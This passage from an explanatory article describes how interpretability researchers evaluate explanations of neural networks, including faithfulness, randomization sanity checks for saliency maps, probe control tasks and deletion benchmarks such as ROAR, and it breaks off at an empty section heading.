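# How interpretability researchers have measured progress in their field

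## What interpretability research produces and why it is hard to score

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units to produce an answer. The number that a unit computes for a given input is its activation. Engineers write a training procedure, which uses large amounts of data to set the parameters that determine what every unit does. The trained network often works very well without its developers knowing how. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) remark in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms their systems learn, and almost never do.

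A good explanation of such a network could help people predict its mistakes, repair it or check it for dangerous behaviour. But the field has never agreed on how to tell good explanations from bad ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that most evaluations relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem. They write that different methods come with incompatible metrics, and that authors often pick examples on which their own method does well and leave out comparisons with simpler methods.

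### The objects under evaluation

A saliency map is a heat map over an image, showing which pixels mattered to a classifier's answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it from derivatives. Their network gives an image $I$ a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$, say "dog". Close to one particular photograph $I_0$, a linear function approximates that score:

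$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ measures how fast the dog score changes as one colour value of one pixel changes. A pixel's brightness in the map is the largest absolute value in $w$ among its colour channels. Saliency mapping is one of the attribution methods, which give a number to each part of an input (for a text, usually each word).

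A probe tests whether some piece of information is present in a network's activations. To look for grammar in a language model, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records one layer's activations at each word, labels the words as nouns, verbs and so on, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on new sentences, that layer probably carries information about parts of speech. But the model may not use that information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, activations can hold information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later layer uses.

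Researchers also describe single hidden units, or neurons, in words, such as "activates on full stops". For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Even an accurate description may not explain what a neuron is used for. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or helping to count sentences. Other neurons have no short description because they are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activated on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

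Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the sparse autoencoder is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature, a property that the original network represents. Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. In 2024, their employer, Anthropic, applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

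A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. Given a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed most of this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

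All of these are claims about a network, and any of them can be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues say researchers should treat them as hypotheses, but have often mistaken them for conclusions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) compares four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and finds that none meets all the ordinary scientific standards of making claims that can be refuted, that others can reproduce, and that predict something.

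### No answer key

Image classification has the kind of score that interpretability research lacks. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a public collection that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. They then ran it on images outside the training set and compared its answers with the labels. Its first guess was wrong 39.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for an earlier network. Some of the labels are disputable, but anyone can repeat the count and see which network did better.

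Researchers have no ground truth to score explanations against, meaning no set of correct explanations known independently of the method being tested. They lack it even when they have a copy of the network and can inspect every parameter and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against having people write the labels, as they did for the pictures, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Intuition is a poor substitute because networks often solve problems in ways that people would not guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

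Scoring a method against the correct answers for some other task does not help much either. Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in images, where the organisers scored each entry against boxes drawn around the objects. Their entry had an error rate of 46.4%, which is respectable for a method trained without boxes; the winner, which had trained on them, had an error rate of 29.9%. But a saliency map is supposed to show which parts of the image the network used, and those may lie outside the box. Some image models, for instance, recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, so an accurate map would highlight the fingers and lose marks for it.

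People who build interpretability tools have run into the same problem. Bricken and colleagues wrote that in machine learning one can usually tell whether a method works from an easily measured quantity, such as the error on held-out data. After a long search, they had found no satisfactory equivalent for sparse autoencoders. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data can supply something resembling it.

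### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without an answer key, researchers can easily end up judging whether an explanation looks right instead of whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper gave the field its standard terms for this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people.

An invented case shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A hospital trains a network to flag fractures in X-rays. Most of the fracture images in its training data came from the emergency department, whose scanner stamps a small letter in the corner, and the network has come to depend on that letter. Two methods each produce a saliency map for the same X-ray. The first map is bright along the crack in the bone. Radiologists like it, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't show the network's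 dependence on the letter. The second map is bright only in the corner. It looks like a software fault to a radiologist, but it is faithful, and only this map would give the hospital a reason not to use the network on scans from another department.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations like the first map. They imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) identifies the resulting harm as unsupported confidence in the model. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, makes a milder complaint of this kind about the Golden Gate Bridge latent. It objects that the label came from the inputs on which the latent is most active, and that the bridge is irrelevant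 most of the time the latent activates.

Jacovi and Goldberg drew a strict rule from the distinction: a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human-made answers. They were less strict about the pass mark. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs it will be wrong. Critics can therefore refute any method with a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead, so that researchers could say for which models, tasks or inputs an explanation is good enough to use. (Research on circuits often uses the word more narrowly. For Wang and colleagues a circuit is faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model.)

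### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier sorted evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) describes this classification as widely used.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. Radiologists would read X-rays with and without the saliency maps, and the researchers would count missed fractures. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test whether the system serves its purpose. They do not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights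 and do better at their work, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its decision.

A human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but it simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Researchers might show them two explanations and ask which is better. They might also use forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

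Functionally-grounded evaluation doesn't involve testing people. It uses a formal property to stand in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree (a flow chart of questions leading to an answer), on the theory that people follow short trees more easily. Anyone can compute such a proxy metric for a new method in an afternoon, but Doshi-Velez and Kim said that experiments with people should first show that the property matters. This condition is important because some common proxies may be unreliable. Speith and Langer report that a model's size does not reliably indicate how understandable it is, and that some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones.

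Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to check results at each level against results at the others. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in every cell. Researchers could use it to work out which less demanding tests predict success on which tasks. They conceded that filling the table would take a lot of resources, since each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

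### Four substitutes for ground truth

Researchers have mostly tested faithfulness itself with four substitutes for the missing answer: random controls, ablation, prediction and planted answers. The fracture network can illustrate all four.

A random control repeats the procedure where there is nothing to find. For a saliency map, researchers can scramble the network's parameters and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it depends little on what the network learned. Some popular saliency methods failed this test in 2018. For a probe, researchers can assign the labels at random and see how well the classifier still does. Controls like these are good at exposing a bad method, but passing one is weak evidence that a method is good, since a map can depend on the parameters and still mislead.

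Ablation means removing or overwriting part of an input or network to see what changes. If the network stops reporting fractures when the letter in the corner of the X-ray is painted over, that suggests the letter mattered. But the network may instead be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. Networks can also compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that take over copying the name only when the usual heads are switched off. And a score built on ablation can rank explanations in the wrong order. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to produce the circuits, a standard score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

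A correct explanation should let someone predict what the network will do, so some researchers test explanations by prediction. The predictor can be a person, as in forward simulation, or another model. In the second case, a language model reads the description of a neuron and guesses its activations on new text, and the researchers correlate the guesses with the real values. This correlation can be high even when the description is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" can still score well because the guesses cover every place where the latent is active, along with many where it is not.

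Researchers come closest to having an answer key when they plant the answer themselves. They write a small network's parameters by hand, compile a program into them, or train a network to have a particular hidden behavior, and then see whether a method finds what they put there. In the hospital example, they would stamp the letter onto fracture images on purpose, confirm that the trained network depends on it, and check whether that corner of the map is bright. These test cases are artificial, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on toy models may encourage methods that fail in the larger systems people care about.

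### Goodhart's law

Once a substitute yields a number, researchers can compete to improve that number. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The version most people know came later and says that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant write that, in general, a metric helps to improve a system up to a point, after which further optimization is useless or harmful.

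A decision tree scored on its depth, for example, can be made shallower by packing three conditions into each question. This improves the score without making the tree easier to read, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Barez and colleagues think something similar is already happening, because researchers routinely show that people can understand their explanations but pay less attention to whether the explanations are faithful, which favours persuasive ones.

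The history of a measure includes how researchers used it. A measure counts as adopted when people outside the group that proposed it use it to judge their own methods. It counts as gamed when someone, intentionally or not, raises the score or shows how to raise it without making the explanations more faithful or useful. It counts as abandoned when researchers no longer treat a better score as a reason to prefer one method over another, even if they still report it.

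## Randomization tests for saliency maps and probes

Between 2013 and 2017 researchers published many saliency methods and chose among them mostly by eye. The plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues are noisy, and later methods gave cleaner pictures in which a viewer could make out the bird or the dog. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, lists five of these later methods and notes that nobody had evaluated any of them quantitatively when they came out. The SmoothGrad paper, which introduced one of the five, says that for lack of ground truth it would "follow prior work and focus on two aspects of qualitative evaluation", which in practice meant looking at the maps.

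A saliency map can look like a good explanation for reasons unrelated to the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. Each test randomizes something the map should depend on and checks whether the map changes.

### Scrambling the weights

In the model parameter randomization test, a researcher replaces weights of a trained network with random numbers and redraws the saliency map for the same image. If the map stays the same, the saliency method is useless for debugging, because it would produce the same map for a network that had learned nothing.

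Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started at the top layer, which produces the class scores, and worked down until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. In the second method, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers a saliency map depends on.

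They illustrated the idea with a model that has two inputs:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $w_1$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $w_2$. The gradient explanation is therefore $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input, so it changes whenever the weights change.

The effect of randomizing the weights is harder to see in methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Suppose the input is $(10, 1)$ and the weights are $(3, -2)$, so that gradient times input gives $(30, -2)$. If the weights are then replaced by the random values $(-0.5, 0.8)$, the gradient becomes larger in magnitude for the second input than for the first. But gradient times input gives $(-5, 0.8)$, where the first input still has the much larger magnitude because its value was larger. Only the signs show that the model is different. An image map drawn from magnitudes would likewise stay bright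 where the image is bright.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They computed it both with and without the signs of the map values. They also used SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look, and a measure that compares the directions of local edges. When they compared gradient maps with pure noise, the averages for all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

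### Shuffling the labels

The data randomization test breaks the link between images and labels. The researchers randomly shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network on them. Such a network can only memorize, so it did no better than guessing on new images, even though it reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argued that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses. They ran the test on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

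| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | Passes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Averages derivatives on the way from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Looks similar, but the signs change |
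| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map | Fails |

Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM gave the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized, on every architecture and dataset tested. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backprop maps somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class.

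Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. After the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of Inception v3, a viewer could still make out the bird from the input photograph in the saliency maps. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when the researchers used absolute values. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The signed values therefore depended on the network's weights, though this was hard to see in the maps.

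GradCAM's pass was also ambiguous. Measured by SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues looked for a substantial change but did not set a threshold.

### Why a random network can outline a dog

An edge detector highlights sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model or training, yet its output looked very similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. The outline of a dog seems like a sensible explanation for the answer "dog", so a viewer can easily mistake edge detection for insight into the network.

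Adebayo and colleagues worked out how this can happen in a very small network. It slides a 3×3 filter $w$ over the image $x$, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get an output $l$. Away from the image border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is not negative, and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of even sky, all the nearby values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. This is true for a random filter as well as a trained one. They offered it only as a guess that something similar happens in deep networks.

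### What a failure proves

The first objection came before the full paper did. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, answered a workshop version that had found integrated gradients insensitive to the weights. They had helped to invent the method, which scores pixel $i$ of an image $x$ against a baseline image $x'$, usually black:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

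Here $F$ is the network's score. A black pixel makes the first factor zero, so its attribution is zero for any network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same digit share hundreds of tied zeros. If the signs are dropped, the rank correlation between the maps is close to 1 whatever the networks have learned. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what multiplying the image by random numbers gives. With the signs kept, it dropped to 0. They added that this did not make the method trustworthy.

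In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplier $(x_i - x'_i)$ from integrated gradients. Without it, the SSIM score on images was almost halved, and the maps looked random from the third scrambled layer on. When they tested BERT, a language model, on classifying the sentiment of sentences, integrated gradients passed with or without the multiplier. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and adding up their scores lets the input's own pattern cancel out, so a method can fail the test on photographs but pass it on text.

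Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed failed randomization tests to the tasks used. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network also responds to whatever is in the image, so its map may highlight the digit too. The two maps then match even if the saliency method works. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test.

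Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group of five classes, which included espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method, and Yona and Greenfeld suggested that passing it may be too weak a condition to distinguish between methods at all. Their evidence is a set of example maps that they compared by eye, which is enough to show that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on the network's weights. On the bone X-rays, however, a doctor looking at the map still could not tell a trained network from a random one.

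### Noise scores well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a conflict between occlusion and randomization tests. The occlusion test replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies, one by one, and measured how far the network's score fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, whereas the randomization test had favoured the gradient methods over Guided Backprop. Occlusion is a form of ablation, so unfamiliar images can distort its results too (one remedy is to retrain the network after removing the pixels). Most of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, but they also gave two mathematical reasons to distrust the randomization scores.

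One concerns SSIM. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, its formula contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. In this test a low score is a good one, so a "saliency method" that printed random numbers would come out near the top. Gradients in deep networks have statistics much like noise, and that may account for part of their success.

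Their other reason is that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers with their learned weights for most of the cascade, and some parts of the image already produce much stronger activations there than others. Random weights in the higher layers seldom reverse this. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for a single unit that receives a strong group of inputs and a weak one. If the groups are the same size and every strong input is at least ten times as large as every weak one, their formula gives the weak group only about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When they randomized a layer in ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained strongly correlated, so a faithful map should hardly change either.

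The point about lower layers is much weaker once the cascade has randomized every layer, and even then Guided Backprop's maps had not changed. Binder and colleagues accepted that an explanation should depend on the weights. They recommended using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, and never to choose between two methods that pass.

### Repairs, and a drift towards ranking

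Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their Smooth version averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noise. Their Efficient version drops the comparison altogether. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

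$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. A positive $q$ means the map lost information when the network was randomized.

The repairs changed the results. Smoothing made the gradient methods look worse and barely affected Guided Backprop. The Efficient version ranked Guided Backprop above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 finding. Every method's maps changed at least a little, so all the methods passed by the yes-or-no standard. A map of random numbers usually ranked low, but in some settings GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked lower still. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether they withstood small disturbances and reacted to large ones. One of the repaired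 versions came first in all 16 comparisons, often by less than the margin of error, and no version scored above 0.74.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests as a way to reject methods for particular tasks, and hoped the paper would lead to better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But researchers have used them to rank methods. Hedström and colleagues describe the original test as treating a bigger change as a sign of a better explanation, and they rank ten methods with their own version. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections of Binder's group, then uses similarity scores to compare the sensitivity of different methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also tabulates similarity by method, but omits SSIM because of those objections.

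Other recent work stays closer to the tests' original purpose. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that a technique for extracting visual concepts passes because a random network yields drastically different concepts for "chain saw". *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the cascade as a routine check on a new image model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient. This is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports, since a lower similarity score may only reflect more noise.

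### Control tasks for probes

Researchers have also used randomization to test sparse autoencoders, by training them on random networks, and to check whether probes are misleading. A probe that labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy may be reading grammar from the activations, or it may have learned the task from the labelled examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe could do by memorizing. The experiments used ELMo, an early language model that represents each word by a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence.

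For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to the word wherever it appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For a linear probe and for a probe with one hidden layer, it came to

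$$97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$$

The probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with the hidden layer can memorize nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. It may still have used grammar, since the control shows only that it could also have succeeded by memorizing. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most popular method of constraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

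Selectivity also changed how one might compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Probes on an untrained network had a selectivity of only 20.6, but their accuracy was 96.3%, so the second layer would look as if it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech if one compared accuracy alone. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the untrained network and the first layer relied more on the identity of the word than probes on the second layer did.

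Critics questioned whether the control was a fair comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, and finds that this does not require tuning probes for selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on the control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper explains that random tags do not guarantee that only the probe can supply the answer, because the activations contain the word's identity, which determines the tag.

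Selectivity can be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two language models through training and found negative selectivity at every stage for two measures of sentence structure, because word identity was easier to read from the activations than syntax. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, and that trend was informative even though the negative sign was not.

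Researchers still regularly use selectivity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), for example, makes it a main metric for probes on modern language models. But the control they use is often looser now. Barez and colleagues define it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that repeated words share a label. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of individual examples, and its probes then average 33.2% on a three-way task, which is chance. Any probe would score about the same, however much it could memorize, because labels shuffled this way contain no pattern that applies to new examples. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question its own random answer, which seems open to the same objection.

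*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the randomization test more carefully. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers transplant it. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

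## Deletion tests for attributions: ROAR and ERASER

The randomization tests of 2018 can detect a saliency map that does not depend on the network's weights, but they cannot show that the network used the pixels the map marks as important. A more direct check is to delete those pixels and measure how far the network's score falls. Researchers were doing this by 2015, and most numerical comparisons of attribution methods for images still use some version of it.

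### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9×9 pixels and ranked the squares by importance according to a saliency map. They filled the top square with random colours and recorded the network's score for its original answer. Then they filled the next square as well, and continued for 100 squares, or about 16% of the image. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares and $f$ is the score, the measure for $L$ squares is

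$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

averaged over all images. (The letters stand for "area over the perturbation curve".) If the score starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.6 and then 0.3, the AOPC is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. If it only drops to 0.8 and then 0.7, the AOPC is 0.1. A higher value means that the map found influential squares sooner.

Samek and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) beat gradient maps and an older method called deconvolution on 5,040 images from each of three collections. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, though they argued that nothing in the test favoured it. On one collection, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. The network had not trained on images from that collection, and the researchers suspected that the network's derivatives were unreliable there.

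Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two forms of the test that most later papers use. For the deletion score, they removed pixels from the most to the least important and plotted the probability of the class against the share removed. A smaller area under this curve indicates a better attribution. For the insertion score, they started from a blurred copy and restored the real pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. They preferred these scores to comparisons with boxes drawn by people. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes one of their examples, in which hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the network's answer.

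Insertion and deletion scores can rank the same methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50, against 0.28 for LRP. But its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.044, about three times LRP's 0.014. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals to the sharpness of the maps. Sharp maps do well on deletion. Spread-out maps do better on insertion, which starts from an image with almost no detail, because they restore more of the secondary evidence.

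Both scores also have the usual weakness of ablation. A photograph full of black patches or coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may make the score fall.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy falls because images with deleted pixels are unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet test image with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar inputs.

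Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), applies this lesson to saliency maps. The researchers computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measured its accuracy on the modified test images, repeating this five times for each setting because training is partly random. If the map found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. With 18 ways of making maps and three collections of images, they needed 540 modified datasets.

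They also ran two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector). The table gives the new networks' percentage accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower is better.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified images) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
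| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random at nearly every level of removal, though Guided Backprop was slightly ahead at 10%. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, often did worse still. When the researchers applied it to gradient maps and removed the 90% of pixels it ranked highest in the Birdsnap photographs, the new networks still scored 65.02%, barely below their accuracy on intact photographs.

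Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the 15 maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues called this result important progress but could not explain why the two methods worked.

The basic methods did worse than random partly because the researchers ranked pixels by signed values, so a pixel with a large negative derivative counted as one of the least important. Squaring the basic maps, with no averaging, moved them slightly ahead of random, but this gain was much smaller than those from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

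There is also a question about what ROAR measures. Hooker and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 16 features, generated by

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature, and the label records whether $z$ is positive. The weight $a_i$ is zero for all but the first four features, so only those four carry information about the label. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ adds a little more. The researchers then deleted features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test evaluates the ranking correctly when the model is retrained.

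But the original model does use those 12 features. They carry the shared noise, and the best linear model uses them to subtract that noise from the other four. An attribution that ranked them highly could be faithful to the model but would still do badly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one whose decisions the map explains. They argued that if accuracy drops, the original network very probably used the removed inputs too. That is reasonable, but if accuracy doesn't drop, we learn much less about the original network, since the same information may be available elsewhere in the image.

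### Holes that give away the answer

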